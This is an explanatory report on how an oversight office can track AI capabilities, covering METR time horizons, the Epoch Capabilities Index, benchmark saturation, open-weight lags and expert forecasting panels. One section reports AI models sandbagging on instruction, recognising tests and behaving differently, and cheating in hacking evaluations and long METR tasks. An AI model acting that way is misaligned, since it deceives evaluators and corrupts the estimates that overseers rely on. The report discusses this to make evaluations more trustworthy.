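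Other conditions made the result an underestimate. AISI notes that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human guide could all have improved performance, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The apparent contradiction with the Zero Energy result may only reflect different meanings of "hardened", since Zero Energy had no human defenders and some of its protections were off. The NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations not to read the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened network, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks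 on their own.

### METR's time horizon

AISI's task-length measure follows a method from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

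METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then tunes the model's scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, runs the model six times on each task in the main set, and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time t, and e is the constant 2.718. METR uses the data to estimate h, the 50 percent time horizon, and β, which is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a probability of one half.

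Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and β is 0.6. For a 30-minute task, log₂(120/30) = 2, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77 percent. For an eight-hour task, p is 23 percent. The 80 percent horizon, the value of t at which p reaches 0.8, is about 24 minutes, so a "two-hour" model meets even this modest standard of reliability only on tasks up to about a fifth as long as its horizon.

METR estimates a doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fitting an exponential trend. If the best horizon rises from two hours to eight in nine months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four and a half months.

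METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the measured trend. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the figure for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The old estimate's wide interval (129 to 211 days) includes the new one, so this fall may be mostly noise. An office that had published only the central figure would still have had to announce that progress was considerably faster than it had said.

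Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in October 2026 the best models had a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80 percent time horizon of 3 to 4 hours. The ratio between the two is close to the one in the example above.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | From early 2023 | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
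| METR, older task set | Mainly software | Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Mainly software | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, as Metavert reported it in October 2026 | Mainly software | Since 2023 | 129 days (4.2 months), interval 104 to 158 days |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours. METR also corrected its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, lowering it from about 14.5 hours to about 12 after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

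METR also warns against reading the horizon as the share of someone's job that a model could do. Its human testers came to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge its overall quality. A 50 percent success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks of around an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

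### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon needs tasks that people have timed. The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach, combining results from many existing benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different papers. Epoch predicts each score as follows:

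score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

In this formula, C_m is the capability of model m (its ECI), and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b on the same scale. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Epoch assigns the same difficulty, 145.4, to two benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI the exponent is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. On WeirdML it is 0.37, which gives 59 percent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range.

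Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. This works because many models have scores on several of the index's 41 benchmarks. Epoch gives an ECI, with a 90 percent interval, only to models with at least four informative scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

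The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and adding 14 points a year to that would give about 167 by November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, and Epoch reported a few days later that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. With the slopes above, a model at 174 should score 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI and 91 percent on WeirdML, so neither benchmark would be much help in measuring its successor.

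When the index launched, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion rate came from comparing the two measures.

Epoch describes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this, comparing the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A different formula could fit the same scores and give a different growth rate. This seems right, and it means that an office should hesitate to announce an acceleration based on the ECI alone. The problem affects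 the ranking of models much less.

A single scale also hides uneven abilities. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both. A reviewer worried about biology therefore needs the biology results, regardless of the overall score.

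### When tests wear out

Every test works over a limited range, and *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff between range and precision. A test with a thousand questions of about equal difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but it can't distinguish between models far above or below it. Varying the difficulty widely extends the range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

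When models score near 100 percent on a test, it can no longer measure much improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model scored only 39 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have been trained on the older ones. An office could find out which by testing a model that predates both sets and so could not have been trained on either.

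A test can also stop being useful before any model scores 100 percent. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which a model fixes real software problems and automatic checks are run on each fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) records that OpenAI declared it no longer useful in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. If a tenth of the checks had this second fault, a model that hadn't seen the problems couldn't score much above 90 percent, so a higher score would suggest that the model had learned the expected answers. At lower scores, nobody can tell which fault has affected the result.

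An office then needs a harder test, and it has to connect the new results to the old ones by giving both tests to some of the same models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, presents a general version of this method.

Suppose an old and a new hacking test both have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 88 percent on the old test and 27 percent on the new one. According to the ECI formula, A's capability is 20 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new test is 30 points harder. Model B comes out later and takes only the new test, scoring 50 percent. B is therefore 10 points above A and would have scored about 95 percent on the old test. The same improvement in capability would raise the score by about 7 percentage points on the old test, compared with 23 on the new one.

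The link between the tests depends on the accuracy of model A's results. If testers used a poor scaffold and A should have scored 35 percent on the new test, the true gap between the tests is 26 points, and B is only 6 points better than A. With several linking models, one bad result distorts the link less. An office should also run the linking models before scores on the old test reach the maximum, because a score of 99 or 100 percent gives almost no information about how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure.

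The Zero Energy range shows how quickly this kind of measurement can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and both of its successors always did. Because no tested model scored in between, the results show that ability increased but give little idea of how much. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI keeps a copy of the old version, including the setup error, it can compare the two versions.

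### Models that nobody submits

An office can't expect every foreign company to submit its models, but it can still run its usual tests when a developer publishes a model's weights.

CAISI, the American testing centre, has tested successive Chinese models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

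Measuring the gap between closed and open-weight models in months is usually more helpful to a reviewer than comparing their scores, because the reviewer can use the lag to estimate when anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities. The AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese open-weight models, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh used a lag of four to six months to predict that open models about as capable as the two Astra models will probably arrive during 2027.

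The lag depends on the test, however. The Trends Report found a gap of four months on an index of common benchmarks and about eight months on METR's time horizon. This may be because developers of open models put more effort into well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that they do. If so, the four-month figure is too low, and private tests give a better estimate.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, began publishing its *Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report* in 2025. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control in models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. The index can stay flat when a model becomes both more capable and better protected, so an office tracking capabilities should look at the capability score separately.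 Checking it separately matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove their protections.

### Models that recognise a test or cheat on it

All of these trends are reliable only if models try their best and follow the rules. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and they can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to, and that its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had sandbagged without being told to, and found none. In a few cases, a model detected the test and behaved differently. The search relied on models' visible reasoning, so it would have missed any sandbagging that a model didn't mention there.

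If every model held back the same share of its ability, the scores would be too low but the growth rate would be about right. If newer models held back a larger share, the measured growth would also be too low. Suppose three successive models could solve 40, 60 and 80 percent of the tasks, and only the third held back a quarter of its ability. The office would record 40, 60 and 60 percent, and might conclude that progress had stopped.

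Cheating inflates the measured trend. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. When METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate, according to Metavert. Staff therefore have to read the records of surprising successes as well as surprising failures, which is slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, though the runs themselves should take about a day.

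### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI has proposed comparing AI with human ability using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and would require no tasks. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

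A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave each correct token. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

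This smoothly falling error is an attractive measure because developers already track it during training, and nobody has to write harder tasks every few months or pay experts to attempt them.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, can make it much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore use it to keep improving a model without exceeding the limit.

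The objections to using perplexity as a trigger for a legal limit look strong. An oversight office could still track it as one more trend, and start its slower tests early if perplexity dropped unexpectedly. For a fair comparison, every model would have to predict the same text, and none could have seen it in training. The office could keep that text secret, but it would also need the probabilities behind each prediction, which the developer would have to agree to provide.

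## Surveying experts and collecting forecasts

An office can ask experts for numerical estimates when a reviewer needs to know what a test result means outside the test, what models can do in areas that have no test, or what models will be able to do over the next one to three years.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity specialists the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. The specialists then estimated the probability that a cybercrime group using the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The researchers repeated the question with harder tasks to link benchmark performance to real-world risk. They could not test this link directly, because that would mean giving a model to criminals and measuring the harm.

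### Three designs

The simplest design is a one-off questionnaire. The office sends everyone the same questions, collects each person's answers privately, and reports the median and spread for each question. This is cheap enough to do with thousands of people, but if half of them misread a question, the office may never find out.

The research project AI Impacts used this design for a survey of thousands of AI researchers that it published in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and that the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Adopting new machines takes time, but 69 years is a long time to adopt machines that already outperform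 humans at every task, so the wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap.

Even with a fixed definition, the way a question was framed could move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. A questionnaire can ask, for example, for the year by which an event is 50 percent likely, or for the probability that it happens within 20 years. The framing effect was about as large as the change between the two surveys, so an office that rewords a question could report a shift in expert opinion that never happened.

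A Delphi panel gives experts a chance to revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer and lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts first answer alone and give their reasons. The organiser then sends everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous professor, and for the professor to revise an answer.

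*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom finished. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, so this figure is not the chance of mass death alone. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

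The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried it on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperatures, so that they could check the answers later. It took about five weeks:

1. Investigate: participants had two weeks to study the questions and answer privately. For each question they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range.
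2. Discuss: the organisers split the 76 participants into eight groups and showed each group its own anonymous answers. Members then exchanged comments through a facilitator for ten days.
3. Estimate: participants privately answered again. Of the 58 who stayed, 45 changed at least one answer.
4. Aggregate: the organisers averaged the second answers.

Letting people choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, but the organiser then has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. For an 80 percent range, the lower bound is

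b − (b − l) × 80/m

where b is the best guess, l the lowest plausible value and m the stated confidence in percent. The upper bound works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess is 12 hours, with a range of 6 to 24 and 60 percent confidence. The distances from the best guess grow by a third, so the 80 percent range is 4 to 28 hours.

The discussion exposed errors that a questionnaire would have left in the average. One participant had estimated 60 starfish per survey tow and corrected this to 0.6, and another had misremembered where the reef was. Participants do not have to agree at the end, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies IDEA to AI, allows experts to keep their first estimates.

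On the reef questions, the pooled answers almost always beat individual ones, and the second round improved both. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also found that IDEA did well against a simple average and a prediction market on geopolitical events.

The main drawback is the work involved. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware risk required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, over at least two rounds, and the process took weeks or months. An office that wants answers every quarter has to ask far fewer questions.

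### Whom to ask

Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people and got 58 complete sets of answers. At that rate, an office that wants 40 would need to invite a little over 200. Asking experts to recommend other experts helps, but it also reproduces their assumptions about who counts as an expert. In the reef study, participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. The participants' backgrounds were not clearly related to how well they did in the first round, so a varied panel is probably a better choice than a prestigious one.

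For AI, an office also needs people who understand both a field such as virology and how AI is developing. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered this combination essential for meaningful estimates, but very rare. The usual substitute is a mixed panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) draws on answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

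People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and their experts also rated only the risks they knew best. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, recruited 421 forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. An office can't remove this selection, but it can publish who answered and compare the groups' answers.

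Saeri and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest for the core research team, but said that some panelists might work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. Reporting only aggregates limits how far one person can move the result, but it also prevents readers from checking whether developers' employees answered differently. Those employees could lean either way, since they may want to talk up a product or play down its dangers. An office should therefore privately record panelists' employers, funding and shareholdings, and publish the median with and without people who have a stake in a developer.

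Some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did about as well as superforecasters on a public test called ForecastBench, but calls the test relatively easy. The forecasting company Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the questions have known answers so far, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop found simulated experts promising but questioned whether they could handle the novel technical knowledge that AI risk requires. For now, an office could use a simulated panel to find confusing questions before sending them to people.

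### Wording questions and settling answers

LEAP's survey asked experts what percentage of its panelists would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23 percent, which LEAP's 2025 report misdescribed as the chance that experts gave to the scenario itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the difference matters.

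Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. A reader who took that for her own forecast of rapid progress would overstate it by about 13 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, but nobody can tell which question each respondent thought they were answering.

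The institute chose the odd wording so that it could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. titotal recommends asking some questions about what experts believe and others that someone can score. This seems right, because a survey with only scorable questions will tend to leave out whatever is hardest to measure.

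Each scored question needs a resolution rule, written in advance, for what counts as the event and who decides. In LEAP's ninth wave, respondents forecast when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count, because both models had already been released. The rule was clear on this case, but a reviewer might reasonably have considered the order exactly the kind of event the question was about.

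A rule also has to cover cases where the data disappear. Hemming and colleagues couldn't score their question about stranded turtles because the method for collecting and reporting the data changed during the survey. An outcome can also fall into a gap in the scale. Saeri and colleagues defined "severe" financial harm as up to $10 billion and "catastrophic" as more than $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no category.

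An office could use conditional forecasts to choose which test results should prompt it to revise its views. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports how likely experts and superforecasters thought AI progress was to become three times faster. Their median estimates rose to 20.5 and 18 percent, respectively, if tests showed AI beating human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Beating humans on day-long research tasks would have given them little new information, because many already expected models to reach the top of that test by 2027.

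### Combining answers and scoring them

If three experts put the probability that a downloadable model will pass a certain hacking test this year at 10, 30 and 60 percent, the mean is 33 percent and the median is 30.

Calculating the geometric mean of odds requires first converting each probability to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three answers of 10, 30 and 60 percent become 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. Their product is 1/14, and the cube root of that is about 0.415, which converts back to a probability of 0.415/1.415, or about 29 percent.

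The three results are close here, but they respond differently to an extreme answer. If the first expert says 1 percent instead of 10, the mean falls only to 30 percent and the median stays the same, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 16 percent. The geometric mean's sensitivity helps if the expert knows something the others don't and hurts if she is just overconfident. The median is the safest choice for a small panel of unknown quality. *AIA Forecaster* reports that taking the median instead of the mean improved accuracy only slightly for superforecasters but much more for the general public.

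The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

| Answer | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Expert at 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
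| Expert at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mean (33%) | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Median (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of odds (29%) | 0.50 | 0.09 |

If the event happens, the expert who forecast 60 percent looks best, but one event isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so the office has to average each expert's scores over many questions. Over the long run, experts get their best average score by reporting what they really think rather than exaggerating.

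The table also shows why pooling helps. The three experts' average score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.15 if it doesn't, and the mean forecast scores 0.04 better in both cases. That gain equals the variance of the three forecasts, so the mean forecast beats the average score whenever the experts disagree. It may not beat the best expert, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

### How well panels have forecast AI

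The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while domain experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3 percent likely.

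The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the trend line. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours simple formulas. Even so, an office that already has a good trend should use it as the benchmark and reserve its experts for questions without one.

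Forecasts of AI capabilities can go out of date quickly. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that it would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

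The panel could have got closer to that pace by extrapolating the trend. METR's doubling time of 4.3 months would have taken the figure to nearly six hours by December, while the experts' answer implied a doubling time of about seven months. Their forecast may still prove right, since Metavert gave a range of 3 to 4 hours in October. But METR had already warned that its tasks were too short for the best models, so the forecast could also come true because the test no longer measures progress.

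The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62 percent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups thought it 50 percent likely that one of the three governments would restrict a release by 2030.

The most worrying forecasting error came from a 2025 biosecurity study. Researchers asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by the time the study came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's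 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that models reached some of the listed abilities in the months after the survey. The experts may therefore have been right about the models available at the time, though they were wrong by about five years about when later models would reach that level.

### Whether the errors point one way

Most of these errors suggest that forecasters underestimate AI, but a study of practical laboratory work found that they overestimated it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27 percent of those with access to AI would complete all three, compared with 12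 percent of those who had only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists did worst, predicting 40 percent for the AI group, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent.

Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners at a laboratory bench. People may generally underestimate models' capabilities and overestimate their practical effects, but this inference rests on a single trial of models from mid-2025.

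The AI Digest's survey doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the 421 forecasters overestimated public concern about AI but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading developers. They expected $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, which explains part of the miss. Their forecasts for five benchmarks were better:

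| Benchmark | At the time | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

On average, the actual gain was 1.19 times the forecast gain, but an office has little reason to increase new forecast gains by 19 percent, because that correction would worsen three of the five forecasts it is based on. It would improve only the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts. The SWE-bench forecast would rise to 94 percent, almost doubling its error.

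Correcting forecasts for an apparent past bias can also make them worse. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. An office that lowered its forecasts in response would have made the errors seen in the 2022 tournament even larger.

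The same thing can happen to an individual. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research came to expect slower AI progress because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast gains that had seemed possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later reported that several new models in a row had exceeded expectations.

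An office can still use past errors to put a range around its central forecast without shifting the forecast itself. In the table, actual gains ranged from 0.78 to 1.74 times the forecast gains. If a panel now predicts a rise of 20 points on a similar test, the office can publish that figure with a range of 16 to 35 points. Five questions are too few for a reliable range, but it will become more reliable as more questions are resolved. The office should keep separate records for benchmark scores, practical effects and dates. It should move the central forecast only if the correction would have improved forecasts on questions not used to calculate it.

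### Standing panels and unreleased models

A standing panel lets an office survey the same people at regular intervals. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for ranking technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. With a new sample each time, changes this small could easily have come from differences in who replied. A standing panel also builds up a record of scored forecasts and can answer quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s.

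One objection to these surveys is that most panelists have never used the models that matter most. When LEAP's eighth wave opened, Anthropic was withholding Mythos. The question about the end of 2026 was therefore partly about a model that already existed, and people with access to it had a large advantage. Developers' employees could provide some of the missing knowledge, but they have commercial interests and usually can't reveal what they know.

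An office that tests unreleased models could brief a randomly chosen third of its expert panel on the confidential results, under a duty of secrecy, then ask the whole panel the same questions. If the briefed group's median forecast is much higher, the office knows that the unbriefed forecasts are out of date and roughly by how much. It may have to keep the size of the gap secret too, since competitors would infer from a large gap that something impressive is coming. This method works only for models that developers have agreed to share.

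Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, doubt that governments should rely on forecasts at all. They point out that influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, yet its preparations did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. They would rather governments imagine many different AI crises and check who could respond to each.

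That is good advice for emergency planners, but a reviewer assessing a submission still has to assume something about next year's models, and it is better to write that assumption down and score it. The objection is much stronger for distant questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost no guide to which long-term risk estimates to believe. An excellent record over twelve months is therefore little reason to trust a panel's forecasts for 2050, and an office should mostly ask it about the next one to three years.

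### A quarterly questionnaire

An office could send out the five items below in January 2027 and repeat them each quarter with the same deadlines, so that the answers always concern the same events. Panelists would have two weeks to answer, a week to discuss the anonymous results and a few days to revise. The office would use a cover sheet to ask about employers, funding, shareholdings and any use of unreleased models in the past six months, and to tell panelists not to disclose confidential information. For items 1 and 4, panelists would give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a confidence level. For items 2 and 3, they would give a probability. They would need to include a sentence or two of reasons with every answer.

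1. What will be the longest 80 percent time horizon, in hours, that METR has published for any AI model by 31 December 2027? The answer is METR's central estimate from its newest task set. If METR gives only a minimum for the leading model, the office records that minimum and leaves the question unscored.

2. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, Britain's AI Security Institute will have reported that an AI model completed a version of its Zero Energy range from a starting position outside the network, without human help, in at least half of ten or more runs? Runs with the model's safeguards switched off count. If the institute has published no test from an outside position by then, the question is void.

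3. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2027, a model whose weights anyone can download will equal or beat the best score that any closed model had achieved on this office's private hacking test by 31 December 2026? The office will use the same tasks, scaffold and token limit as for the closed model, and will test each leading open-weight release within 30 days. It will state the score to beat on the questionnaire.

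4. Suppose that a randomised trial repeats the three core laboratory tasks of the 2025 novice study, over eight weeks and with at least 100 novices, using AI models released in 2027 or later. What percentage of the group with AI access will complete all three tasks? The first such trial to publish results by 31 December 2028 settles the answer. If there is none, the question is void.

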